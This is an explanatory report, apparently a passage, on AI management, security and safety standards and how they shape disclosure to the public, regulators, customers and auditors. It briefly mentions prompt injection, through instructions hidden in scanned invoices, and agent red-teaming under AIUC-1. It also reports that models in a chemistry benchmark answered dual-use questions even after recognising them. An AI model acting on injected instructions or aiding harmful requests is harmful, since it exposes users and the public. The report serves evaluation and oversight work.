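# AI security and safety standards in 2025 and their effect on transparency

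## What AI standards are and whom their disclosures reach

AI standards are documents that set common requirements for companies that build or use artificial intelligence. They cover how to manage risk, what to record about a model, how to report tests and how to protect files from tampering. Companies follow them to show customers and regulators that their practice meets a recognised norm, and governments rely on them for technical detail that a statute leaves out. Several standards competed for adoption in 2025. The bodies that issued them had very different powers, and a company could follow some of them without telling the public anything about a particular model.

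The word "standard" has a narrow and a wide sense. The International Chamber of Commerce's *AI governance and standards* (2025) uses the narrow sense, in which a standard is a document that a rules-based voluntary body develops by consensus to specify requirements, guidelines or characteristics of a product, service, process or system. It treats codes of conduct and guidelines as separate instruments that people sometimes confuse with standards. But much of what AI companies followed in 2025 came from outside these formal bodies. In the wide sense, a standard is any documented, repeatable set of requirements or formats that many organisations can follow, whether a formal body, a government agency or an industry group wrote it. An organisation adopts a standard when it uses it and can point to some sign of that use, such as a certificate, a signature to a code, a published document or a signed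 file.

### From voluntary text to binding rule

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001, a formal standard for how an organisation manages its AI work, in December 2023. An independent auditor can certify that an organisation meets it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released the AI Risk Management Framework, a government framework, in January 2023. It arranges similar work under four functions (govern, map, measure, manage), but nobody issues certificates for it.

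Industry specifications tend to be narrower and more technical. In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, published a specification for model signing, which attaches a cryptographic signature to model files so that users can check who released them and whether anyone has altered them. Other industry groups maintain formats for AI bills of materials, which are machine-readable lists of the models, datasets and licences in an AI system.

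The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a set of commitments that developers can sign to show how they will comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing is optional, and developers may demonstrate compliance by other means (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, is a law that requires the largest developers of the most capable models to publish a safety framework, a policy describing which severe risks they test for and what they do about them.

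Only the law is binding by itself. The other texts gain force when somebody with power over a company refers to them. The clearest legal route is in Europe, where the European Commission tasked two regional standards committees, CEN and CENELEC, in May 2023 with writing standards for the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems. Anda Bologa, writing for the think tank CEPA, reports that the committees published the first in July 2026, on how providers organise and document quality control. Once the Commission formally recognises it as a harmonised standard, a provider that follows it will be presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act. Following it remains voluntary, but a provider that doesn't must prove compliance another way.

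American lawmakers have tied standards to law more loosely. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) reports that Colorado's original AI Act recognised both the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for a legal defence. Colorado repealed and replaced the Act in 2026, so a company that had adopted either one for that defence could no longer rely on the original provision. SB 53 goes less far. It requires a large developer to describe how it incorporates national standards, international standards and industry best practices, but does not name any, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

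Buyers can get a similar result through a contract. Dhiman finds that US agencies and procurement processes increasingly treat the NIST framework as an expected baseline, even though it remains voluntary. According to CEPA, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives nervous corporate clients evidence that an outside auditor has examined a company's AI management. Insurers can also make cover, or its price, depend on an audit. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched in 2025, built its business on this idea and wrote its own standard for AI agents, AIUC-1.

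Consultants sell tables that match ISO clauses with NIST functions and articles of the AI Act. Dhiman argues that these tables mislead where they suggest that one text can replace another. An ISO certificate covers an organisation's management system, while the AI Act sets duties for a particular AI system and whoever puts it on the market, so a certified company can still sell a system that breaks the law.

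### The bodies and their changing names

ISO and IEC are non-governmental organisations based in Geneva, and they run a joint committee on AI in which national delegations vote as equals. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) describes the committee as the most active in the field but identifies two weaknesses: it works slowly, with revisions typically every five years, and most of its standards are behind a paywall. Members of the public therefore have to pay to read the requirements behind an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Private certification bodies, not ISO, inspect companies and award the certificates.

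NIST, part of the US Department of Commerce, houses an office that has had three names in three years, which makes the office's documents hard to follow. The office began as the US AI Safety Institute, and in June 2025 NIST (2025) announced its conversion into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). During 2026 the federal government replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts consider the change more aspirational than accurate. By late October the office had adopted the new term too, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* now describes its remit. The office makes voluntary agreements with developers, tests models for risks to national security, and helps industry write voluntary standards. ANSI's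 *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026) reports that a related membership body, the AI Safety Institute Consortium, became the NIST AI Consortium in May.

The British counterpart changed its name from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute in February 2025. NIST's news list includes joint work with it under both names. The institute mainly does testing and research, while two industry groups focus on shared guidance. The Frontier Model Forum, founded in 2023 by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, publishes papers on managing severe risks from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. The Coalition for Secure AI, formed in 2024, operates under the standards consortium OASIS Open and works on protecting AI systems and their supply chains.

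### Safety and security

Safety concerns harm that an AI system does, or that a person does with it, while security concerns protecting the system from attack, theft and tampering. The EU code separates safety measures, such as filtering, training a model to refuse certain requests, and opening access in stages, from security measures, which guard against unauthorised access to the model. SB 53 makes a similar distinction, with one item for the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous and another for the cybersecurity of unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters that determine how a model responds. Some texts deal mainly with security, including the UK's voluntary AI Cyber Security Code of Practice, for which the UK government has a separate *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*.

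An organisation's name does not reliably show whether it works on security or safety. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, studies whether models could help someone build a weapon, which is a safety question in the sense above. The two also depend on each other. A thief who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters, so a claim that a hosted chatbot is safe rests partly on how well the company protects those weights.

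### Four audiences, three levels

Disclosure means releasing information to a specific audience, which for AI is mainly the public, regulators, customers or auditors. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that California's SB 53 requires developers to publish their transparency reports, while similar duties under the EU AI Act require disclosure directly to regulators. Both regimes reach both audiences to some extent. Developers also give California confidential summaries of the risks from their internal use of their models, by default every three months, and the state exempts these from its public records law. Signatories of the EU code give the European Commission's AI Office their complete, unredacted safety framework, and publish a summary only in some circumstances.

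Customers, including companies that build products on someone else's model, can request documentation under the EU code and should normally receive it within 14 days. Auditors see internal records that no other outsider sees, while everyone else usually receives only a certificate and a statement of its scope. The code also provides for outside evaluators, who should receive free access to a model's most advanced versions, including variants with minimal safeguards, unless a similarly safe model is already available.

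Information also varies in depth. At the lowest level, a developer only makes a statement; at the next, it gives enough detail for a reader to assess the statement; and at the highest, an outsider can verify that the statement is true of the system in use. An analysis by the California State Assembly places SB 53 near the bottom of this scale because the bill prescribes no particular standards for disclosures and requires developers only to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. The law does forbid materially false or misleading statements, except those made reasonably and in good faith. This gives developers a reason to be honest, but it doesn't give readers a way to check what they disclose.

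### A worked example: "we tested this model for biological risk"

A statement about biological testing in the document accompanying a model could describe three different activities. *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026), from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), separates capability tests (can the model do the task?), safeguard tests (do the controls stop it from helping?) and uplift studies (do people perform better with the model than without it?). It adds that none of them directly measures biological risk. To infer risk from a score, an analyst needs a threat model covering who the attacker is and what path leads to harm, plus evidence that the model removes an obstacle on that path. High marks on a knowledge test are weak evidence of risk if the attacker still lacks materials or laboratory skill.

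A developer's statement that it tested a model doesn't show that the test could have found anything. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot in which some participants attempted a complex laboratory procedure with ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and others with the internet alone. The paper acknowledges that the study was too small to produce statistically significant results. A developer that ran a similar study could truthfully say it had tested its model, but readers would learn nothing from that about the danger.

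Who learns about a developer's test for dangerous biological capabilities depends on which standard, code or law the developer follows. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would look for a working process for assessing risk, and the certificate would not include the test result. A company using the NIST framework would record the test under "measure", with no outside check. A signatory of the EU code whose model falls under the code's safety chapter would describe its evaluations in a report to the AI Office before release. Its customers would learn less, because the code's standard documentation form covers matters such as licensing, architecture, training data and energy use, and artificialintelligenceact.eu lists no category in it for dangerous-capability tests. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a summary of the assessment, its results and the extent to which third parties took part. It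 may redact passages to protect trade secrets or public safety, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the original for five years.

A summary of that kind records the developer's claim, but readers need much more detail to assess it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) is a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmark results, written in consultation with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Among other things, a report should state which model version the developer tested, which safeguards were active, how many questions there were, how human experts scored on them, and what result would have ruled a dangerous capability in or out. Small omissions matter because details of the test can affect its scores. For instance, when OpenAI tested its o3 model, it changed a published laboratory-protocol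 benchmark from multiple choice to open-ended questions, which made the test harder and its scores unsuitable for direct comparison with the original. NTI notes that running a model at "high" reasoning effort instead of "max" can also shift its score, and reports do not always mention the setting. STREAM grades only the reporting, so a poor test can do well if it is fully described.

Verification is harder still, partly because there are good reasons to withhold details. Publishing them can help attackers, and models can learn the answers to a test that circulates widely. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes an example from a neighbouring field. DualChem is a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses, on which the company Scale AI tested roughly 30 models. The models answered about half the questions correctly,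 and the best model got about 67% right. They usually answered even when they had recognised a question as dual-use. Scale withholds the data so that no model has seen the questions, which makes the scores more trustworthy but prevents readers from rerunning the test.

To get around this, McCaslin and colleagues propose that the developer give the sensitive details to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and publish that party's statement in its own report. The institute can then check the claim, but everyone else has to trust the institute. The check also covers only the configuration tested, so if the developer later changes the safeguards or someone steals the weights, the result no longer describes what people are using.

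Official guidance on the tests is still unfinished. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which was open for comment until March 2026, acknowledges that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". Its companion on uplift studies, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), came out as a draft on 24 November and is open for comment until 22 February 2027. NTI's group plans a shared reporting template but will not certify evaluations or audit safety frameworks.

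The main candidates of 2025, some of them older texts still gaining adopters, compare as follows.

| Candidate | Author | Object | Main audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and IEC | Organisation | Auditor; customers see the certificate |
| AI Risk Management Framework | NIST | Organisation | Customers, where they ask |
| General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Independent experts, for the European Commission | Organisation and model | Regulator; customers for some documents |
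| Safety frameworks | Each frontier developer | Organisation | Public |
| STREAM | McCaslin and colleagues | Model | Public; a third party for sensitive details |
| AI Cyber Security Code of Practice | UK government | Organisation | Customers |
| AI bills of materials | Industry groups | Model and file | Customers |
| Model signing | Open Source Security Foundation | File | Anyone who downloads the model |

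## Management and security standards: what they require and who adopts them

Of the main AI standards in 2025, only ISO/IEC 42001 leads to a certificate from an outside auditor who has inspected the company. AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM hold one, according to CEPA. The auditor examines how a company manages its AI work but doesn't have to test any model. Most of the other standards involve even less outside checking, because companies follow them privately or answer a questionnaire about themselves.

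### How a company earns an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

A management system is the set of policies, roles, records and reviews that an organisation uses to run part of its work. ISO/IEC 42001 applies this to AI. It shares its clause structure with two older and much more common standards, ISO 9001 for quality and ISO/IEC 27001 for information security, so a company already certified to either one can reuse much of its paperwork.

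The company first chooses which products, teams and sites its management system will cover. A firm with fifty AI products can certify just one of them. The company also works out its role, because a firm that builds AI has different things to manage from one that only uses it. Senior managers then adopt an AI policy and assign responsibility for carrying it out.

The company then carries out a risk assessment and an impact assessment. The risk assessment covers what could go wrong, how likely it is and how much it would matter. An annex to the standard lists typical sources of risk, such as a lack of explainability, or model drift, where a model gets worse as real-world conditions diverge from its training data. The impact assessment covers consequences for individuals, groups and society, and a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42005, explains how to do it in more detail. The company sets its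 own criteria for how much risk it will accept. *CORTEX* (2025), a paper that proposes a scoring system for AI risk, points out that ISO/IEC 42001 has no technical classification of AI failures and no method for scoring them. Two companies could therefore rate the same defect differently and both conform to the standard.

Next the company chooses its controls, the measures that reduce the risks it has found. Dhiman counts 38 controls in the standard, grouped under nine objectives. The company writes a Statement of Applicability, which records which of these controls it applies, which it leaves out and why. This is probably the most useful document in the system for an outsider, but the company doesn't have to publish it.

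Once the system is running, the company carries out an internal audit to see whether people do what the documents describe. Managers review the results and correct the failures before the outside audit begins. KPMG (2025) divides the outside audit into a review of the documents, a review of how the company puts them into practice, and later surveillance audits. A certificate typically lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year. Getting certified usually takes six to 12 months, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How ISO 42001 Strengthens AI Cybersecurity and Data Privacy*.

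### Rules for the auditors

For the first year and a half, certifiers worked from a draft of the standard for auditing AI management systems. Mark Thirlwell of the British Standards Institution (BSI) told Infosecurity Magazine in 2025 that the audit market could "become the wild west". BSI sells these audits and stood to gain from stricter entry requirements, but the concern was reasonable, because a buyer who sees only the certificate has little way of telling a careful audit from a quick one.

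In July 2025, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, which adds AI-specific requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for organisations that certify management systems. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) explains that these were added because the market was new and needed specific criteria for auditors' competence. The text published by ISO/IEC (2025) has separate requirements for general and specific technical knowledge. It also has sections on conflicts of interest, outside experts, remote auditing, sampling across several sites, and suspending, withdrawing or reducing the scope of a certificate. A mandatory annex governs audit time, which matters because certifiers compete on price and the easiest way to cut the price of an audit is to spend fewer days on it. A second annex gives examples of how to calculate audit time.

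National accreditation bodies assess whether a certifier is competent to issue a particular kind of certificate. BSI began offering ISO/IEC 42001 certification in January 2024, but the UK Accreditation Service did not accredit it for this work until January 2026, when BSI became the first certifier accredited under the UK scheme. The American accreditation body followed in March, and BSI (2026) then announced that it was the first certifier to hold American, British and Dutch accreditation. Someone relying on an older certificate should therefore check who had accredited the issuer at the time. The rules for auditors are in ISO/IEC 42006, a 31-page document that ISO (2025) sells separately for 159 Swiss francs.

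### One certified cloud service

Suppose a company sells twelve cloud services and certifies one of them. The certified service reads scanned invoices and answers questions about them, using a language model licensed from another company. The risk assessment lists misread amounts, one client's data leaking into another client's answers, and instructions hidden in an invoice that make the model misbehave. The impact assessment considers a small supplier who goes unpaid because of a misreading. As controls, the company has a person approve large payments, logs every change of model version, and has the model's developer agree to give notice of updates.

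The auditor reads these documents, interviews engineers, checks a sample of the log and traces a few complaints from receipt to correction. If the invoice service passes, the certifier issues a certificate for it. Different people then have access to very different information about it.

| Reader | What the reader can normally see |
|---|---|
| Public | The certificate: company, scope, certifier, dates, and the version number of the Statement of Applicability |
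| Customer | The certificate, user documentation and whatever the contract provides, which may include the Statement of Applicability |
| Auditor | Risk and impact assessments, change logs, incident records, staff training records, internal audit reports and minutes of management reviews |

The certificate that LL-C (2026) issued to Auditdata, a Danish software company, in April 2026 is just as brief. It covers the use of AI to support software development, operation and product improvement, in consulting, and in the company's internal processes. It cites version 02 of the Statement of Applicability, gives the date of the last on-site audit and is valid until April 2029, but it doesn't name any model. It may not be used to label products, processes or services. Outsiders can use a code to confirm on LL-C's website that the certificate is valid, but they can't verify the work behind it.

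The public would not learn how often the invoice service's model misreads an amount or whether hidden instructions can still manipulate its output. The company could switch to a new model version the week after the audit without any change to the certificate. The scope excludes the other eleven services and the training of the licensed model, which another firm carried out.

AWS has published more than most companies about what its certification covers. In November 2024 it announced a certificate for Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe. A year later it reported passing its first surveillance audit "with no findings", meaning that the auditor found no breach of the standard in the management system. The audit didn't measure how many mistakes Textract made reading documents that year, and Bedrock's customers can't use the result to compare the models it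 offers.

### Frameworks, registries and security guidance

The NIST AI Risk Management Framework covers many of the same topics but doesn't require an audit. It describes outcomes an organisation should aim for, such as knowing which AI systems it runs and measuring their risks, and lets the organisation decide how to achieve them. It also names seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, including safety, security and accountability. In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, which identifies twelve areas of risk and proposes more than two hundred actions, each matched to one of the framework's four functions. A company can choose the actions that suit it, and nobody outside the company has a right to see the result.

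The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, launched STAR for AI in October 2025. A company answers a long questionnaire about its controls and publishes the answers in a public registry, where customers can read them without asking. The first level relies on the company's own answers. The second level adds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, so an auditor has at least looked at the management system behind them. A STAR entry can therefore give the public more detail than an ISO certificate does, even when nobody outside the company has checked that detail.

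Unlike these standards, AIUC-1 combines an audit of policies with tests of the product. It applies to AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, and covers areas such as data protection, security, safety and reliability. Testers try to make the agent leak data, follow hostile instructions or give harmful answers, and repeat the technical tests every quarter. These tests come closer to showing what the agent will do, which is what customers usually want to know. But the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which wrote the standard, also earns money from insurance that builds on it, so it has an interest in both wide adoption and credible results.

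ISO/IEC 42001 touches on security, but Thirlwell told Infosecurity Magazine that it can't give comprehensive guidance on cybersecurity and that specialists should use it together with ISO/IEC 27001. Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF), released in 2023, sets out security principles and includes a self-assessment that helps companies find weaknesses in their data, infrastructure, models and applications. Google later gave SAIF's risk catalogue to the Coalition for Secure AI, which publishes papers that anyone can use and doesn't issue certificates.

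EN 304 223, a European standard from the telecommunications standards body ETSI, turns the principles of the UK's voluntary AI Cyber Security Code of Practice into requirements for each stage of a system's life, from design to disposal. Developers have to keep an inventory of their AI assets (an AI bill of materials can serve as part of it), document where training data came from and record changes to models and prompts. They also have to give recipients of a model's components cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints of files. Recipients can use the hashes to check directly that a file is the one the developer released, but not to check other claims about it.

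ISO/IEC 27090 covers attacks on AI systems and ways to address them. AI Era's *ISO/IEC 42001* reports that ISO/IEC 27090 reached its final draft on 12 March 2026 and entered an eight-week ballot, with publication expected in mid-2026. The standard offers only guidance, so companies can't certify against it.

| Standard | What a company records | Who sees the record | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
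| NIST framework and generative AI profile | Whatever it selects under the four functions | The company; customers if they ask | Voluntary; NIST is revising the framework |
| STAR for AI | Answers about its AI controls | Anyone who uses the registry | Voluntary; two levels |
| AIUC-1 | Policies, safeguards and test results for an agent | Auditor and testers; customers see the certificate | Private standard with a yearly certificate |
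| SAIF | Answers to a self-assessment | The company | Google guidance; no certificate |
| Coalition for Secure AI papers | Nothing mandatory | Nobody outside, unless the company chooses | Free guidance; no certificate |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Assets, data sources, changes to models and prompts | The company; recipients of a model for some items | Voluntary European standard |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Nothing mandatory | The company | Final ballot began in March; guidance only |

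The number of overlapping standards has annoyed some of the people expected to use them. In SC Media's *Why existing AI security standards fall short*, Elad Schulman, who runs Lasso Security, argues that these standards define AI differently, require different controls and mostly can't be enforced. He wants one universal standard with concrete controls and independent certification. His company sells AI security products, which a single standard would make easier to sell. His complaint about different controls is still fair, because a customer who compares a STAR questionnaire, an AIUC-1 certificate and a supplier's statement that it "follows SAIF" is comparing three different kinds of evidence.

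### How many organisations have a certificate

Nobody keeps an official worldwide count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. NovelVista, a training vendor, cites industry estimates of about 350 certified organisations by mid-2026. ISMS.online, which sells compliance software, put the number at fewer than 500 in early 2026. Both companies profit when the standard looks important and early adopters feel they are ahead. Neither figure comes from a census, though the two are of the same order of magnitude.

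ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, has few certificates compared with ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard. A summary of the 2024 ISO Survey by GlobalSTD (2025) gives 96,709 certificates for ISO/IEC 27001. Using a separate count for ISO/IEC 42001, which the summary doesn't list, there is roughly one AI management certificate for every 280 in information security. The comparison is rough because the dates differ and one organisation can hold several certificates. ISO/IEC 27001 has also had more time to gain certificates, as companies have been able to certify against it since 2005.

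Adoption is better measured against the number of organisations that use AI. EVS, the Estonian standards body, reports that 20% of enterprises in the European Union used AI in 2025. That is hundreds of thousands of businesses in the EU alone, so certified organisations are well under 1% of the firms to which the standard could apply.

Certification is much more common among the largest suppliers. The six that CEPA names include several whose models and cloud services other companies build on, so a count of certified organisations understates how many customers deal with a certified supplier. The count also makes the audits look broader than they were, because AWS, Google and Microsoft certified only parts of their AI operations, according to CEPA. Microsoft's certification, for example, covers named products such as Microsoft 365 Copilot.

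A developer of frontier models and an airport can hold the same certificate, although they manage very different risks. AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)* says that Anthropic received the first one in January 2025, followed by IBM's Granite models, the software company UiPath and Changi Airport in Singapore. However, AWS had announced its own two months before Anthropic.

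### Why companies adopt these standards

There are few good independent surveys of certified companies. Most of the available evidence is interviews, vendors' marketing and arguments about what ought to motivate a firm. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of accountability for language models, found a similar shortage in a wider field. After screening 4,512 records, the review included 122 primary studies, and most of the mechanisms in them were supported by arguments but few measurements.

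Customer demand seems to be the strongest motive for adopting standards. A purchasing department that can't evaluate a model can still require a certificate, and the supplier can show the same certificate to every buyer. Alexandru Voica of Synthesia, a London company that makes AI video, told CEPA that standards gave the firm a structure for managing AI risk, data security and privacy while laws lagged behind. This is one company's account, but the commercial logic applies widely. CEPA expects large companies to absorb the expense of overlapping standards, while small vendors may struggle to pay for consultants and auditors.

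The legal benefits of ISO 42001 certification are weaker than sales material tends to suggest. ISMS.online lists regulatory readiness as the first reason to certify and calls the standard "the leading candidate" for demonstrating conformity with the EU AI Act, but the European committees wrote a separate standard for that purpose. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, argues that a company accused of negligence could still use a certificate as evidence that it took due care. The court would have to decide whether that care was enough.

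Pressure from insurers to adopt AI standards is so far mostly a proposal. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that insurers consider which standards a policyholder has passed an audit against, and that reinsurers encourage insurers to make some standards a minimum condition for cover. According to the paper, most AI agent risk currently falls under policies written for other purposes and isn't priced. An insurer that hasn't priced a risk has little reason to offer a discount for reducing it. The paper cites one survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, and another in which only one in five businesses reported a mature model for governing autonomous agents. Trout works for the company behind AIUC-1, which would benefit if insurers followed the recommendations,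 though the paper's many co-authors include people from universities, insurers and AI developers.

### Why Europe's standards ran late

CEN and CENELEC received their task in May 2023, about a year before the EU adopted the AI Act, so they began work on requirements that politicians were still negotiating. They missed the original deadline of April 2025.

The committees also couldn't simply adopt the international standard, so they had to write a new text built around Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to run a quality management system. Slides from a webinar by BSI (2026) compare the article with the existing texts. Article 17 requires a strategy for complying with the law, including the procedure for proving conformity, which neither ISO 9001 nor ISO/IEC 42001 supplies. It also requires providers to verify and validate the design of each AI system, while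 ISO 9001 has only generic provisions on making products.

A European standard normally goes through a public enquiry and a later formal vote, with time for comments and redrafting. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures in October 2025 to deliver the standards by the last quarter of 2026, including permission to publish a draft directly after a positive enquiry vote. Skipping the formal vote saves time but removes another chance for national members to object. The openness of the process was already in dispute, and in November 2026 the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) addressed the wider complaint.

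Without a harmonised standard, each provider has to work out for itself what a general legal requirement means in engineering terms and defend its answer to a regulator. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the law's high-risk duties because the standards weren't ready. The resulting amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of those duties would have applied. It moved the duties for stand-alone uses such as recruitment and credit scoring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

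The change came so late that the review by Chaturvedi and colleagues still describes the high-risk duties as having applied since 2 August 2026. The postponed duties include technical documentation, record-keeping and instructions that allow the organisations using a system to interpret its output. Companies deploying stand-alone high-risk systems will have to wait 16 months longer before the law entitles them to those instructions.

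The committees finished the first standard, EN 18286, shortly before the amendment took effect. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* reports that CEN and CENELEC approved the text in June 2026, and they published it in July. The standard gained legal effect when the Commission cited it in the EU's Official Journal, which Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, dates to 14 October. Under the original timetable, the new duties would have applied for more than ten weeks before providers could rely on a harmonised standard.

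EN 18286 covers only part of what the EU AI Act requires. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) places it in a broader suite of standards. Following the standard gives a presumption of compliance with the Act's quality management requirements. Other articles of the Act cover whether a particular system is accurate or secure enough.

Document numbers add to the confusion because "EN" marks any European standard, not only those harmonised under the AI Act. In March 2026 the European bodies adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard, which iTeh Standards' *March 2026* (2026) lists as EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026. It isn't a harmonised standard under the Act, so a company certified to it gets no presumption of compliance. The same is true of EN 304 223, which ETSI did not write under the Commission's request.

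### Certifying the process or the product

Critics object that these standards certify paperwork, because a company can hold regular meetings, keep tidy records and still release a dangerous system. The textbook on data governance gives the example of an invented company whose software reads chest X-rays. In one deployment, at Indian health centres, the software also books follow-up appointments and orders tests for some patients without a human approving each step. The company has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. According to the textbook, the certificate would satisfy a distributor that wants proof of good governance, but it wouldn't show a court whether the software should have been allowed to order tests.

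The paper also scores how far the standard covers each part of such a system, on a scale from 0 to 3. Training data, the model and feedback get 2, and everything else gets 1, including the agent's authority and its actions. These scores are the paper's interpretation of the text, not measurements. The paper scores agents low because the standard addresses them directly only by requiring a company to consider a system's degree of autonomy when it assesses risk. The company may then decide that a high degree is acceptable.

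The underlying problem is that ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't set a minimum level of performance. It can require the invoice company to decide how many misread amounts are acceptable and to check whether it stays below that number. Dhiman similarly observes that the standard doesn't define which risks are unacceptable, which depends on context, contracts or the law. Product standards usually do set a limit. Trout and colleagues cite Underwriters Laboratories, which American insurers founded in 1894 to deal with the new hazards of electricity, as the precedent for more prescriptive standards for AI agents.

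Defenders of process standards reply that test results go out of date quickly because developers change a model's weights, safety filters and instructions after release. A system that passed in March may behave differently in April. A good process requires the company to test again after any important change. Records also matter after an accident. If the invoice service pays a supplier ten times too much, an investigator needs to know which model version was running, who approved it and what the tests showed. A company that never had to keep those records may be unable to answer, even if it wants to.

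The reply convincingly shows that process records are necessary for checking safety, but not that they are sufficient. An auditor can't examine a decision that nobody wrote down, and without a process behind them, product tests would soon describe an outdated version of the software. But if a company chooses a bad risk limit and keeps complete records, an auditor can still confirm that it stuck to the limit, and its certificate will look the same as a careful competitor's.

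There is little evidence on the outcomes of adopting these standards. CORTEX cites two studies, in logistics and clinical settings, that found better resilience, reputation and customer trust after companies introduced ISO/IEC 42001. But reputation and trust can improve without a change in the product, and companies that seek a certificate early may have been better run to begin with. A more useful study would compare incidents at certified and uncertified companies with similar products, before and after certification.

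Newer standards have started to narrow the gap by attaching requirements to individual systems. EN 18286 follows Article 17, so a provider needs procedures for verifying and validating each high-risk system. AIUC-1 goes further by requiring testers to attack the agent itself at regular intervals. Trout and colleagues want insurers to base prices on both such test results and what they learn about a company's governance. Unlike current auditors of management systems, these insurers would have a financial reason to find out whether the tests predict losses.

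## Published safety frameworks and the rules that require them

Frontier developers address large-scale dangers, such as a model helping someone attack a power grid, in a document called a safety framework. A customer learns almost nothing from a supplier's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate about whether its newest model poses such dangers. Companies began publishing frameworks voluntarily in 2023. In 2026, California required the largest developers to publish one, and signatories of the EU's code of practice had to show a regulator an unredacted copy. The rules specify in some detail who receives a framework but mostly leave companies to decide how strict it is.

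### How a company practice became law

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy required stricter safeguards for more capable models, so the company had to decide which test results would count as dangerous before it had a finished product to sell. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

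Later that May, at a summit in Seoul, companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, 20 leading AI companies signed, and their pledges included withholding models that pose unacceptable risks. Each company decides for itself which risks are unacceptable, and nobody can fine a signatory that breaks its commitments. CSIS thinks the light wording probably reflects negotiations with the companies in the weeks before the summit.

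The EU's AI Act, adopted the same year, required developers of the most capable models, in broad terms, to evaluate their models, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice filled in the details in July 2025, and the first commitment in its safety chapter was to adopt a safety framework.

California took longer to settle on frameworks. Its first attempt, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and placed duties on auditors and the operators of computing clusters. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and commissioned an expert report, which recommended more transparency. Scott Wiener, the senator behind SB 1047, then wrote the much lighter SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. In the bill's text, as reproduced by AGORA, lawmakers found that the major developers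 had already made publishing a framework "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and New York and Illinois have since used it as one. New York's legislature had passed its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes with lawmakers. The final amendment, which the law firm Wiley dates to 27 March 2026 in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, replaced the original text with one that follows California's almost clause by clause. Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi,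 Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

### One invented threshold, from risk to decision

Suppose a developer worries that its next model could help criminals attack water utilities. Its framework might deal with this risk as follows.

The company first describes the risk as a scenario in which a small criminal group with little expertise uses the model to break into the systems that control pumps and valves, and shuts down several utilities at once.

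It then designs a capability test. The model gets 20 simulated utility networks, each with a security flaw that nobody has published. It has ten hours to work on each network without human help, and the model succeeds on a network if it takes control of the pumps.

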